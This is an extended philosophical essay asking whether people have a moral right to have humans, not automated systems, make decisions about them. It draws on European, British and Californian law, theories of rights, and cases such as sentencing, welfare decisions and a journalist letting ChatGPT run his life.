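# Is There a Moral Right to a Human Decision?

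## What would a right to a human decision be a right to?

A right to a human decision is a person's claim that a human, not a machine, make certain decisions about them. Lawyers, philosophers and legislators have proposed it for prison sentences, welfare payments, loans and dismissals from work, and some version of it has existed in European law since 1978. They disagree about what the right would entitle people to, and about whether it is a moral right or only a rule that some legislatures have found useful.

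Sentencing is the usual example. Suppose a court convicts a man of burglary and a program, instead of the judge, sentences him to three years, based on his record, the facts of the offence and the outcomes of several thousand earlier cases. Many people would object even if three years were a sensible term, about what an experienced judge would have given. John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford, discusses this reaction in AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview with the research programme where he is a senior fellow. He asks whether the reaction is justified, and then whether the reason is that there is a right to a human decision. The reaction could be justified without such a right, because letting a program sentence people could be reckless or ugly even if the burglar had no right against it.

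### The basic terms

A human decision is one whose outcome a person settles by their own judgement, even if a machine advised them, while an automated decision is one whose outcome a machine settles without a human judging the individual case. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq describes State v. Loomis, a 2016 case in which a defendant challenged the use of a computed risk score at his sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge, holding that a judge may consider such a score but may not make it the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.

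A right, in the sense used here, is a claim that one party holds against another. The burglar would be the right-holder. The duty-bearer, who owes him whatever the right guarantees, would be the court, or the state behind it. A right-holder waives a right by releasing the duty-bearer from the duty. If the burglar can waive his right, he may tell the court that he would rather have the program decide.

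A legal right exists because some body of law recognises it. A moral right is a justified claim on others that holds whether or not any law does so, and a human right is a moral right that every human being has simply as a human being. International lawyers also use "human right" for something in treaties and custom, which is better called a human right in law. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, gives three marks of that legal kind: everyone has it, nobody can lose it through status or conduct, and states owe duties to uphold it. (Waiving a right on one occasion is not losing it. A person who lets the police search the house today can refuse them tomorrow.)

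### Four things the right could require

People mean different things by this right. Shany notes that existing laws variously ban certain automated decisions, let people opt out of them, or grant a right of appeal. In a fourth arrangement, a human approves the machine's output before it takes effect.

Suppose a freelance translator asks her bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank's scoring program marks down uneven monthly income like hers, so it would reject her application.

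Under a ban, the bank may not let the program decide. A loan officer has to read the file and make the decision. The officer may well refuse her too, and may take three weeks to decide, but she never gets a refusal from a machine. She cannot waive the ban, even if she would prefer the program's answer in thirty seconds.

Unlike the ban, an opt-out gives the translator control over who decides, because she can ask for the loan officer before the program processes her application. If she doesn't ask and the program refuses her, she has no grounds for complaint. The opt-out is worth little, though, if the bank hides it on the fourth screen of the form or if the human route takes so long that no sensible person would choose it.

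In human review, an officer reconsiders the program's refusal after the applicant objects. This is valuable if the program has mistaken a late invoice for a lost client. But the officer starts from an existing refusal, and the applicant has to do the work of getting it changed. Applicants who are too busy or too discouraged to object are left with the program's decision.

Sign-off is the hardest of the four to assess from outside. The program recommends refusal, and an officer has to approve it before the letter goes out. If the officer reads the file and is free to reverse the recommendation, the translator has received a human decision in the full sense. But if the officer approves four hundred recommendations in a morning, the decision is automated, even though it carries a person's name. The translator cannot tell from the letter alone which kind she received.

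In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2025), one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, asks whether a law that reserved judging for humans should let them simply endorse an AI's advice. He expects that checking the advice in every case would be slow and expensive, if it remained possible at all. He is less worried about humans reviewing decisions made by AI. He suggests that people with personal injury claims might well prefer to have an AI set their damages at once rather than wait two years for a judge to reach a similar figure, especially if they could still appeal to a human judge.

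Tasioulas understands the right as primarily a right to have a human make the decision in the first place. He says this in his first answer, correcting AI2050's introduction to the interview, which presents it as a right to have a human review what an AI has decided. On his view, an appeal would not give the burglar what he was owed, however careful the appeal judge was. He adds that the right obviously cannot cover all decisions, and that the difficult part is working out which ones it does cover.

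Huq offers a useful correction to all four versions. People choose what a machine-learning system predicts and which data it learns from, so every automated decision involves people at some point. He concludes that claims to a human decision are really about when a human is involved. The bank's engineers exercised judgement about freelancers in general months before the translator applied, but she wants someone to exercise judgement about her own case.

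### From Weizenbaum to Article 22

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that there are things computers ought not to do even if they can. Tasioulas restates this thesis as the claim that no computer should be allowed to take certain decisions, and calls the right to a human decision one manifestation of it. But the thesis is different from the right, because handing a decision to a computer can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular, while a right is a claim that some person holds.

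Two years later France passed a law on data processing and civil liberties. Its second article barred courts from using automatic processing that describes a person's profile or personality as the basis for any decision that involved appraising human conduct. Another clause extended the rule to administrative decisions. Shany summarises the law as a ban on relying solely on such processing, but the clause on courts, as Huq reproduces it, is stricter because it omits the word "solely". Read literally, it would bar the Wisconsin judge from using the risk score at all.

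The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 turned the ban into an individual right. Article 15 obliged member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects". Member states implemented this differently. Italy's 2003 decree combined two of the four forms, an absolute prohibition on purely automated processing in judicial proceedings and a right to object when a private company made the decision. None of this seems to have changed much in practice. Huq knows of a single German decision that touched on the right, and the court there found that credit scoring fell outside it, so the right would not have helped the translator.

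The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive and has applied since May 2018. Under Article 22, a person has the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In some of these cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result.

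It is hard to say which of the four forms this is. A right "not to be subject to" something could mean that the bank must not do it, or that the translator may object if it does. Huq calls the article an opt-out in one place and a prohibition in another. The exceptions make it more like a right to review. A bank that can show that automation is necessary for its loan contracts may let the program refuse the translator, provided that an officer will look again if she asks. The article does not apply at all if a human plays a real part before the decision is made. The EU's advisory working party on data protection wrote in 2018 that human involvement has to be "meaningful" to count, but the regulation contains no test of what is meaningful.

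Later texts differ in what they provide. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's revised data protection treaty of 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant, purely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". A bank might satisfy this by hearing the translator out, without having a person make the decision. By December 2023, when Shany wrote, the treaty had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed to enter into force. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people reject purely automated decisions that significantly affect their interests. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles and not a statute, includes the possibility of opting out in favour of a human alternative. Shany reads the spread of such texts as a sign that a new legal human right is emerging.

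### The law at the end of 2026

Europe is currently moving towards more automation. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would change the contract exception. On a strict reading of the present rule, the translator can argue that automation was not necessary for her loan, since an officer could have read the file. The amendment would remove that argument. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that automation could then become lawful simply because a company had built its business around it. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group, and is not neutral, but the draft text supports her on this point.

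The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, have wavered. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), their first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), seems to take both positions. Its explanatory recital describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but adds that a company may automate a decision under the contract exception even if a human could have taken it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 10 November, explains that the European Parliament has yet to settle its position and that EU leaders hope to finish the simplification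 packages by the end of 2027. Until a change becomes law, the existing wording of Article 22 applies.

Britain kept a copy of Article 22 when it left the EU. In May 2025 Vos observed that AI already decided many administrative matters, such as the amount of a pension or benefit, and that the public generally did not object, regardless of the article. The following month Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which limits the general restriction to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other decisions, an organisation may automate if it informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the outcome, and offers human intervention. Of the four forms of the right, British law now mostly provides review.

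California has moved in the opposite direction, but only for decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If an employer relies on one "primarily", a human must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, and the employer may not use a result that the human cannot corroborate. The Act therefore combines a ban on sole reliance with a human sign-off that requires more than a signature. How demanding the sign-off is will depend on the courts, because the legislature did not define "primarily relies".

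### Why a legal rule does not prove a moral right

The rules on automated decisions could create legal rights without reflecting an existing moral right. EU law, for example, gives shoppers fourteen days to return goods they ordered online, but nobody thinks people had a moral right to exactly fourteen days before the law was passed. The fact that so many legislatures have adopted rules on automated decisions is some evidence of a moral right, and Shany finds dignity and accountability among the reasons lawmakers give. But mentioning dignity in a preamble doesn't show that dignity requires a human decider, and several of these rules have simpler explanations.

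Politics explains much of what California's law covers. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reported that Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, calling it "overly broad". According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and would have applied to independent contractors as well as employees. The bill he signed covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees. If there is a moral right to a human decision, the fact that a narrower bill was easier to sign does not show that contractors lack it.

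The European rules grew out of data protection, which suggests a different wrong from the one Tasioulas has in mind. The French law and the 1995 directive were both aimed at profiling. If profiling is what wrongs the translator, then a loan officer who fills in the same scoring sheet by hand wrongs her just as much, and replacing the program with the officer would not help her. The drafters' intentions do little to settle which reading is right, because Huq found scant evidence of why they included Article 15. One scholar suggests they feared automation would reduce people's role in important decisions, but Huq fairly replies that this only restates the rule.

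Another reason to require a human decision is prudential. Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced SB 947, defended the bill by saying that AI systems have been "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments" (quoted in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, 2026). That is a good reason to put a human in charge of dismissals for now, but it weakens as the software improves and no longer applies once the software makes fewer and less serious mistakes than supervisors do. Tasioulas intends his claim to hold even then, because he thinks how a decision is made matters in itself. He needs a different argument from McNerney's to show that.

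## What makes something a right and not only a preference?

A preference is anything a person wants, for any reason and however strongly. A defendant may prefer a human judge, and even be willing to give up a great deal to get one, but this does not show that the court owes him one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained why in *Preference and urgency* (1975), in an argument about people who ask others for help.

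### Wanting something badly

Almost any policy helps some people and burdens others, so judging one requires a standard for comparing these effects. Scanlon calls a standard subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. On a subjective standard, the more someone wants a thing, the more it counts.

Scanlon thinks subjective standards give the wrong results. He imagines a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man's claim on a stranger for help with the monument is still weaker than his claim for help in getting enough to eat, even if both kinds of help would burden the stranger equally. Scanlon writes that the strength of a claim to help with an interest "depends upon what that interest is", and it need not match the importance the man attaches to it. He allows that the man's devotion may give him some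 claim to help with the monument, but holds that a truly urgent need gives a stronger one.

Suppose a welfare claimant would give up a month's payment to have an officer read her file instead of a computer program. Her willingness to do so is good evidence of how much she dislikes having a program judge her. But to tell how strong a claim she has on the officer's time, we would need to know what a human decision does for her, or why someone in her position should have one.

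Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, quotes the monument passage and rejects it while discussing whether the state should give poor people cash or goods. He argues that a cash benefit is income that already belongs to the recipient, not aid, so the state should no more control how it is spent than it should control how wages are spent. If building monuments is a waste, he argues, the state should ban it for rich and poor alike. That may be right about cash, but Scanlon was comparing claims to other people's help. Being free to spend his wages on a monument does not entitle a man to his neighbours' help in building it. The claimant who wants an officer to read her file is asking for someone's working time, so Scanlon's comparison applies to her.

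Scanlon's own doubt is more serious. He concedes that the reasons for using an objective standard "seem inconclusive and possibly circular". For example, someone might argue that defendants have a right to a human judge because their interest in having one is urgent, and then explain the urgency by saying that people have a right to a human judge. To avoid this circularity, a defender of the right has to describe the interest in terms that a person who doubts the right could accept.

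The monument builder also shows that a person can have a strong claim to something he doesn't much want. He ranks food below the monument, but his claim to food is stronger. Similarly, the burglar from the sentencing example might prefer the program, perhaps because the local judge is known for long sentences, but he may still have a right to a human judge. If he tells the court to use the program, he waives that right, which he could only do if he had it.

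A person can also have a strong preference without having a right. A customer of a film-rental site may detest its automated recommendations and miss the man who used to run the video shop. The company has a commercial reason to please her and might do well to hire a few critics. But she can ignore the recommendations and rent what she likes, and the company doesn't owe her a human recommender, however much she wants one.

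### Four cases

People object to machines taking over decisions in very different settings. In the own-life case, a man asks a chatbot what to eat, which job to take and whether to leave his girlfriend, and does whatever it tells him. In the vows case, a woman learns that a chatbot wrote the wedding vows her husband read to her. In the benefits case, a program at a welfare agency stops a woman's payments, and no official looks at her file. In the sentencing case, a program sentences a burglar to three years in prison. Someone could find all four cases disturbing and still think that only one or two involve a right.

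### Three accounts of rights

Violating a right has consequences that other wrongdoing does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, someone who breaks a duty to a particular person wrongs that person, and normally has to apologise and make amends. A rich woman who gives nothing to charity may be acting wrongly, but she owes no particular poor person an apology. So if the burglar has a right to a human judge, a court that lets a program sentence him owes him an apology even if three years was the correct term. If using the program is only a bad practice, the court should stop using it, but it has not wronged him.

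A right also carries a different kind of weight from a preference. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps because they override ordinary social aims such as saving public money. If defendants merely prefer human judges, a government can weigh that preference against the judges' salaries and decide the salaries are too high. If defendants have a right to human judges, saving money is not by itself a good enough reason to replace those judges.

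Philosophers disagree about what gives a person a claim of this kind. Interest theorists think rights protect people's interests, meaning what makes their lives go well, which may differ from what they want. In the best-known version, Joseph Raz's, a person has a right if some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason, other things being equal, to hold that someone else has a duty. The burglar would therefore have to name something that a human judge does for his well-being and a program does not, and show that it is important enough to give the court a duty. A large stake in the outcome is not enough. A woman whose husband holds a winning lottery ticket has a strong interest in the payout, but the lottery owes the money to him.

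Raz's definition requires the right-holder's own interest to be sufficient to put others under a duty, which makes it hard to apply to rights that mainly serve other people. Journalists claim a right to protect their sources, and Raz concedes that a journalist's own interest is not enough to justify it. He bases the right on the public's interest in independent media. Frances Kamm, who favours a different account of rights, objected that the journalist's interest then does not meet the definition's requirement.

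Some arguments for human judges have the same problem. If the best reason for having them is that the public trusts courts more when people run them, the state has a reason to employ them, but that reason concerns the public more than the burglar. An interest theorist would have to explain why the burglar in particular may complain if the state stops. Raz could reply that even the right to free expression rests partly on the common good, but the burglar would still need some interest of his own in a human judge.

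Will theorists think that a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, called the right-holder "a small scale sovereign". For example, a person who has received a promise can insist on it or release the promiser. On this view, the burglar has a right to a human judge only if he can decide whether the court must provide one. A bank customer's power to opt out of automated loan decisions would pass this test. But a strict will theorist would have to say that a flat ban on such decisions gives her no right, even if the legislature passed it for her benefit.

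Critics of the will theory point out that nobody can waive the right not to be enslaved, which seems to be one of the most important rights people have. Infants and people in comas cannot control anyone's duties, but they surely have a right not to be tortured. Under the will theory, a claimant with severe dementia would also have no right to a human decision about her benefits, although she may be less able than anyone to notice a program's mistake. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan has proposed a compromise in which a right gives its holder as much control over the duty as serves the holder's interests. This would allow an unwaivable right to a human judge if defendants were better off without the power to waive it, for instance because prosecutors would pressure them into waiving it.

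The will theory also doesn't explain why the burglar should control this duty in particular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* traces Hart's answer to a single basic right, the equal right of everyone to be free. But a three-year sentence takes away the same amount of freedom whether a judge or a program imposes it. The burglar's freedom explains why the court needs a good reason to lock him up, but it doesn't explain why a human should decide.

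Status theorists base rights on what a person is rather than on what benefits them. The American philosopher Warren Quinn argued that a person's body and mind are parts of him, so it is fitting that he have the main say over what others do to them. Denying him that say would be "a grave indignity", whether or not it promoted human welfare overall. Kamm explains free speech similarly. People have minds of their own and can express them, and anyone who refuses to recognise their option of speaking fails to respect them. Quinn and Kamm are explaining why people have rights, while Raz and Hart disagree about what rights do for the people who hold them. These are different questions, so someone could say that the burglar has a right to a human judge because of his status as a person, and also that he may waive it.

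To establish a right to a human decision on this basis, a status theorist would have to show that something about being a person makes it fitting for only another person to decide certain things about them. Such an argument would suit Tasioulas because it would not weaken as programs improved.

But such an argument is hard to establish. Jeremy Bentham complained in 1796 that the doctrine of natural rights was "so much flat assertion". Thomas Nagel, who defends the status view, admits that philosophers have found it extremely difficult to explain the special value the view attributes to each person. Status theorists also struggle to explain the detailed shape of particular rights. Free speech protects harsh attacks on public figures more than on private citizens, although both are equally persons. If being a person entitles the burglar to a human judge, it would seem to entitle a driver to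 a human decision about her parking fine too, which is much harder to believe.

The parking fine is easier for interest theorists, who can say that less is at stake. But they have too many interests to choose from, and critics accuse them of starting with the right they want and then finding interests that support it. Defenders of human judges invite this suspicion if they begin with accuracy, switch to public trust once the programs become accurate, and then switch to the comfort of a human face once the public trusts the programs.

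### Vredenburgh's test

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh sets out a more systematic test for proposed rights in *The Right to Explanation*. She uses it to argue that institutions owe people explanations, which people need to stand up for their own interests, but the test can apply to other rights too.

She takes from Scanlon's later work the idea that rights limit what individuals and institutions may do at their own discretion. Such limits burden decision-makers and can harm third parties or even the right-holders, so she sets three conditions. First, the limit must protect an interest that is morally weighty, shared by many people, and under a standing threat, one that arises from how institutions normally work and not from one official's lapse. Second, the limit must be necessary, meaning that it protects the interest better than the alternatives would. Third, the burdens and harms must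 be tolerable, meaning that the arrangement is justifiable to each person, so that nobody could reasonably reject it.

This last condition differs from an ordinary comparison of total benefits and burdens. Suppose a welfare agency has 6,000 claims waiting and twenty officers who can each decide ten a day. The officers would need thirty working days to clear the queue, while a program could do it overnight. If most claimants would rather wait for a person, the total might favour the officers. Vredenburgh sets out the complaints people would have without the right and those they would have with it. Without it, a claimant might complain that a program refused her claim without anyone looking at her circumstances. With it, a claimant near the back of the queue might complain that she has no savings and cannot buy food for six weeks. If the agency can pay her something while she waits, her complaint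 is much weaker. If it can't, she may reasonably reject a rule that makes everybody wait for an officer.

Vredenburgh also divides her task in two. She has to show that people have a right, and then that it is a right to an explanation and not to something else. Anyone who defends a right to a human decision has the same two tasks, and it is easy to complete only the first. The woman in the benefits case has a weighty interest in not losing her income by mistake. Most people share that interest, and a large welfare system constantly threatens it. So she probably has a right to some protection, but that protection could be advance notice of the decision, a quick appeal, or a more accurate program.

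A right to a human decision could be a moral right even though nobody in 1900 could have needed protection from automated decisions. Vredenburgh has a good answer to worries of this kind, which is that rights can depend on institutions. Some rights, such as the right to life, protect interests that people have strong reason to want protected under many different social arrangements. Others protect interests that people have because of the institutions they live under. For example, people who need private property to carry out their plans have a strong interest in getting credit on fair terms, but hunter-gatherers have no such interest. A right to a human decision may likewise have arisen only when institutions became able to make decisions without people. Whether it could then be a human right is a separate question.

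### Five questions

These accounts suggest five questions for anyone who claims a right to a human decision:

1. Who owes the duty?
2. What is the ground, meaning the interest or status that is supposed to justify the right?
3. Does the ground require a human, and not just accuracy or fairness?
4. Is the cost tolerable?
5. Would another protection do as well?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill criticises how often people assert rights without considering who would have to provide what they are asking for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child's right to education, which would be practically useless unless some competent body, such as an education authority, had a duty to provide it. In the sentencing case, the state could meet the duty by appointing more judges. It is much less obvious who would owe anything to the man in the own-life case.

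The benefits case shows why it isn't enough to find a weighty ground. Vredenburgh describes a program that the Australian government used to detect people who had received too much welfare. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Suppose the woman in the benefits case picks fruit, earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and claims benefits for the other half. Such a program would credit her with $1,000 in every fortnight, even those in which she earned nothing, and could wrongly flag her as overpaid. She would have a serious grievance. But an official who applied the same formula by hand would make the same mistake, and a program that used her actual payslips would not. If her ground is an interest in receiving the correct amount, it supports a right to a better calculation, whether a person or a program does it.

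Something other than a human decision might also protect her better. If the government published its formula, a welfare charity could spot the error once on behalf of every seasonal worker, whereas workers who each had their own officer might have to argue the point separately. In the abstract of a talk on this right, listed on Oxford University's events site, OxTalks, the speaker suggests that broader principles of justice, which cannot be reduced to individual rights, may often do more to achieve what people want from a right to a human decision. Such a principle might require the agency to test its formulas on people with irregular earnings before using them on anyone, which would protect the fruit picker without giving her a personal claim to an officer's attention.

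A status theorist could object that the questions about burden and alternatives favour the interest theory. If a human decision is only a means to something else, such as accuracy, it makes sense to look for a less burdensome means. But if the burglar should have a human judge because of his status as a person, a published formula cannot take the judge's place. The objection is fair, and whether an alternative would do as well does depend on what grounds the right. Someone who showed that a person's status requires a human decider could easily rule out the alternatives, but that would be hard to show.

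The harm done by respecting a right still matters on the status view. Nagel accepts that some evils are great enough to justify murdering or torturing an innocent person to prevent them. If rights as basic as those can be overridden, so can a right to a human judge, for instance if a shortage of judges kept innocent defendants in jail for years awaiting trial.

Even then, it would matter whether the defendants had a right or only a preference. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a right can leave obligations even when something more important overrides it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a starving man may be entitled to eat a pie cooling on someone's windowsill, but he should apologise to the owner afterwards and pay for it if he can. A court that used a program during a shortage of judges would similarly owe something to the people it sentenced, perhaps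 a new hearing once a judge was free. If they had merely preferred a judge, the court could regret disappointing them but would have nothing to make up for.

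## Does letting a chatbot run a personal life violate anyone's rights?

In the summer of 2025, a journalist at a men's magazine decided to spend a month asking ChatGPT for advice and following it. His account, Esquire Singapore's *From Hinge Dates to Haircuts, I Let ChatGPT Dictate My Life* (2026), describes a mild version of the own-life case. He got a fringe cut and spent half an hour every morning on stomach exercises. He asked whether to get wallpaper, hire a cleaner and wear stripes the next day, and the answer was yes each time. When he asked whom to date, ChatGPT listed several types and recommended a craftsperson with an interest in philosophy, so he went out with someone who worked in construction. Although he has three doctors in his immediate family, he also asked ChatGPT whether he could take Alka-Seltzer with ibuprofen, and he didn't read the precautions in the answer.

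At the end of the month he described himself as "glad to regain my free will", but he had kept much of it throughout. He found the first exercise plan exhausting and asked for a lazy person's version. He ruled out dating an "ethical tattoo artist" because he didn't want to be disinherited. His hairdresser picked the fringe from several suggestions. The man in the own-life case goes much further, since he obeys the chatbot even about his job and his girlfriend.

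### What might be wrong with living like this

The most serious criticism of the journalist is that he no longer governs his own life. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that people have to exercise their autonomy as well as possess it. Someone who could decide for himself but lets something else govern him lives "heteronomously", a term they take from Immanuel Kant. Blind obedience to authority is heteronomous, but Kant said the same of acting on whims and choosing arbitrarily, which makes the journalist's life before the chatbot look less autonomous too. He calls himself very indecisive, and says that he keeps dating the same emotionally unavailable type and always has one martini too many. On his date with the construction worker, he followed ChatGPT's conversation tips, listened closely and hardly drank, so he may have governed himself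 better than usual that evening.

He could also be accused of laziness, and he more or less admits it. He didn't use the time he saved to write a novel or learn a language. By the fourth week he also missed other people. He wanted to ask his father about painkillers and argue with his friends about whether to go out. A person who takes every question to a chatbot may get good answers but lose the conversations he would have had.

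These are all reasons to live differently, but the journalist's rights were violated only if somebody owed him human decisions. ChatGPT didn't owe him any. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that AI systems are not moral agents and so cannot have duties, although the people who design and use them can. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, may have owed him some care in how it built the product, but it never agreed to find him a human adviser. His father would presumably have answered the question about painkillers if the journalist had asked him. Above all, the journalist chose the arrangement and could end it whenever he liked. If his friends had confiscated his laptop to stop him, they would have interfered with his right to run his own life.

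A court could not say the same to the burglar, who never chose to have a program sentence him.

### Could he owe the decisions to himself?

The only person left who might owe the duty is the man himself. People say things like "you owe it to yourself to think about this", and some philosophers believe such remarks are literally true.

Many duties that seem to be owed to oneself are really owed to others. *Kantian Duties to the Self Explained and Defended* gives the example of an airline pilot's duty to stay sober, which concerns his own body but is owed to other people. If a pilot let a chatbot decide whether he was fit to fly, his passengers could complain. The claim that a man wrongs himself by letting a chatbot run his personal life has to be stronger, because it requires that he owe himself his own judgement even if nobody else is affected.

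Kant thought that people had many duties to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* lists duties including developing one's talents, being honest with oneself and avoiding servility, which for him included flattering, begging and letting others violate one's rights. Not everything he proposed is persuasive. For instance, he thought that cutting one's hair to sell it was "not altogether free from blame". A defender of these duties therefore needs more than his authority.

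The American philosopher Thomas Hill made a better case in a 1971 essay on servility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* recounts one of his examples, the Deferential Wife, who devotes herself to serving her husband because she believes this is a woman's proper role. She may be content, and her husband benefits. Hill thinks something is still morally wrong, because she either doesn't understand her own rights or values them less than other people's whims.

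The journalist is not much like Hill's Deferential Wife. He wanted visible stomach muscles and a romantic partner, and he used ChatGPT to pursue those goals, as a cook uses a recipe. Hill's diagnosis would apply to a man who let a chatbot decide whether he should leave his girlfriend because he thought his own view wasn't worth consulting. Even he would not be putting another person's wishes above his own, as the Deferential Wife does.

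Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that nobody can have duties to themselves at all. His argument has three premises:

1. If one person has a duty to another, the second has a right against the first.
2. Whoever has a right can give it up and release the other person from the duty.
3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

If a man owes his friend $5, the friend can cancel the debt. If he owed himself $5, he could cancel it whenever he liked, so Singer concluded that it wouldn't be a debt at all. Likewise, if the man in the own-life case owed himself a careful decision about his job, he could cancel that duty by opening the chatbot. Singer took "you owe it to yourself" to be an emphatic way of saying that you have every right to do something and would be foolish not to. If a friend had said it to the journalist about the painkillers, that is plausibly what the friend would have meant.

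Kant noticed the problem himself, and the most popular answer to it comes from his followers, who say that duties to oneself do not come with rights. A creditor can demand his money or waive the debt, but a person's duty to respect himself comes from what he is, so he cannot waive it. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, objects that a duty nobody may enforce or waive looks more like moral advice. Even if the Kantians are correct, their answer does not show that a person who lets a chatbot run his own life violates a right, because it denies that duties to oneself come with rights.

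Paul Schofield defends something closer to a right. He argues that a person can make demands on himself from a later point in his life. Suppose a man of 22 lets a chatbot choose his career and is stuck in it, miserable, at 40. On his view, the 40-year-old has a complaint that the 22-year-old could not have waived, because at 22 the man did not yet have his older self's perspective. Baehni (2023), reviewing Schofield's work, calls this the first compelling way out of Singer's objection. Muñoz thinks it forbids too much. A patient who has her wisdom teeth removed causes herself later discomfort to avoid worse. She does nothing wrong, although on Schofield's view she cannot consent in advance for her later self in the dentist's chair.

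Whoever is right about the teeth, the 40-year-old's complaint has little to do with chatbots. He would have the same complaint if he had chosen the career himself after five minutes' thought, and a much weaker one if the chatbot had chosen well.

Muñoz instead rejects Singer's third premise, arguing that people can be bound by duties to themselves until they release themselves, just as a student who can drop a course at any time still has to turn up until she drops it. Schofield replies that a duty one can escape at will doesn't bind anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yuliya Kanygina answers that a person releases himself only if he decides autonomously. Her example is Linda, a diabetic who knows the risks, asks herself what harm a piece or two of cake could do, and eats some. Linda hasn't released herself from the duty to look after her health, because she was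 weak-willed and negligent.

On this view, the journalist probably did nothing wrong by getting a fringe, but he may have wronged himself over the painkillers. He hadn't read the precautions, and consent given to another person with so little information would not count for much.

If a man violates anyone's rights by letting a chatbot run his life, they are most likely his own. But his right against himself would be a right to reasonable care, and he can take reasonable care while delegating a great deal. If he thinks it over for a week, decides that he wastes too much time on small choices, and lets a chatbot choose his meals and clothes, he has violated no right. Nor would his right give anyone else a duty to decide for him, so it could not support a right to a human decision from courts or welfare agencies.

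### Is it beneath him to take a chatbot's advice?

The philosophers van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) that some uses of chatbots offend the user's own dignity. They start from Stephen Darwall's account of the respect that people owe each other. If a man is standing on someone's foot, she can tell him to move without having to persuade him that moving would make the world better. By addressing him, she recognises him as someone who can understand a demand and act on it, and he recognises her authority to make demands on him when he moves.

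This recognition must be mutual. Someone who grants another being authority over him and gets none in return has submitted to it. "Is There a Moral Right to a Human Decision?" illustrates this with the Roman emperor Caligula, who according to legend wanted to make his horse a consul. Senators who had to treat the horse's "advice" as a colleague's would have humiliated themselves, because the horse could not have recognised them as anything. Chatbots cannot recognise their users either, the paper argues, but they produce all the phrases that people use to show respect, which tempts users into treating them as equals.

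The authors consider some uses harmless. A person who asks for the weather in Oslo is giving a command, as he might to a cash machine. Asking for a weekly workout schedule is harmless too. But a user who wants a schedule that increases his productivity without neglecting his family is asking the chatbot to judge what counts as neglect. By this standard, the journalist did nothing wrong in asking for an exercise plan, but he shouldn't have asked whom to date. The date went well, but that wouldn't change the authors' view, because they regard putting one's interests above one's dignity as a typical failure of self-respect.

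The argument's weak point is the step from advice to authority. The woman whose foot hurts gives the man a reason to move by demanding that he move. The journalist, by contrast, tried ChatGPT's conversation tips because he thought they might work, which is also why people follow tips in a magazine column. When he ignored a suggestion, he didn't owe ChatGPT an explanation. The authors respond that an adviser is normally someone with experience who can take the blame if the advice is bad, and that phrases such as "I emphasise" encourage users to see chatbots this way. They accept that treating the chatbot as a fancy search engine may reduce the risk, but doubt that many people can keep this up.

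The journalist tried to think of ChatGPT as a person, and even looked for a name for it, but nothing seemed right. Yet when a new version flattered him less, he missed the old one enough to switch back.

Even if the argument succeeds, it condemns treating a chatbot as an equal rather than handing decisions over to it. A man who let a chatbot make all his decisions, but thought of it as an elaborate coin toss, would not be open to the objection, even though he had given up far more of his life than the journalist did. The person whose dignity suffers is the user, so the argument gives nobody else a duty to decide for him.

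### Vows and break-up messages

Linda Eggert, a philosopher at Stanford who works on the right to a human decision, told AI2050 that some things may be valuable to do ourselves even if AI could do them better, and suggested wedding vows as a possible example. Her point is about value rather than rights. But vows also involve a second person, and a wife who finds out that a chatbot wrote her husband's vows is likely to feel that he has let her down personally, even if she cried when she heard them.

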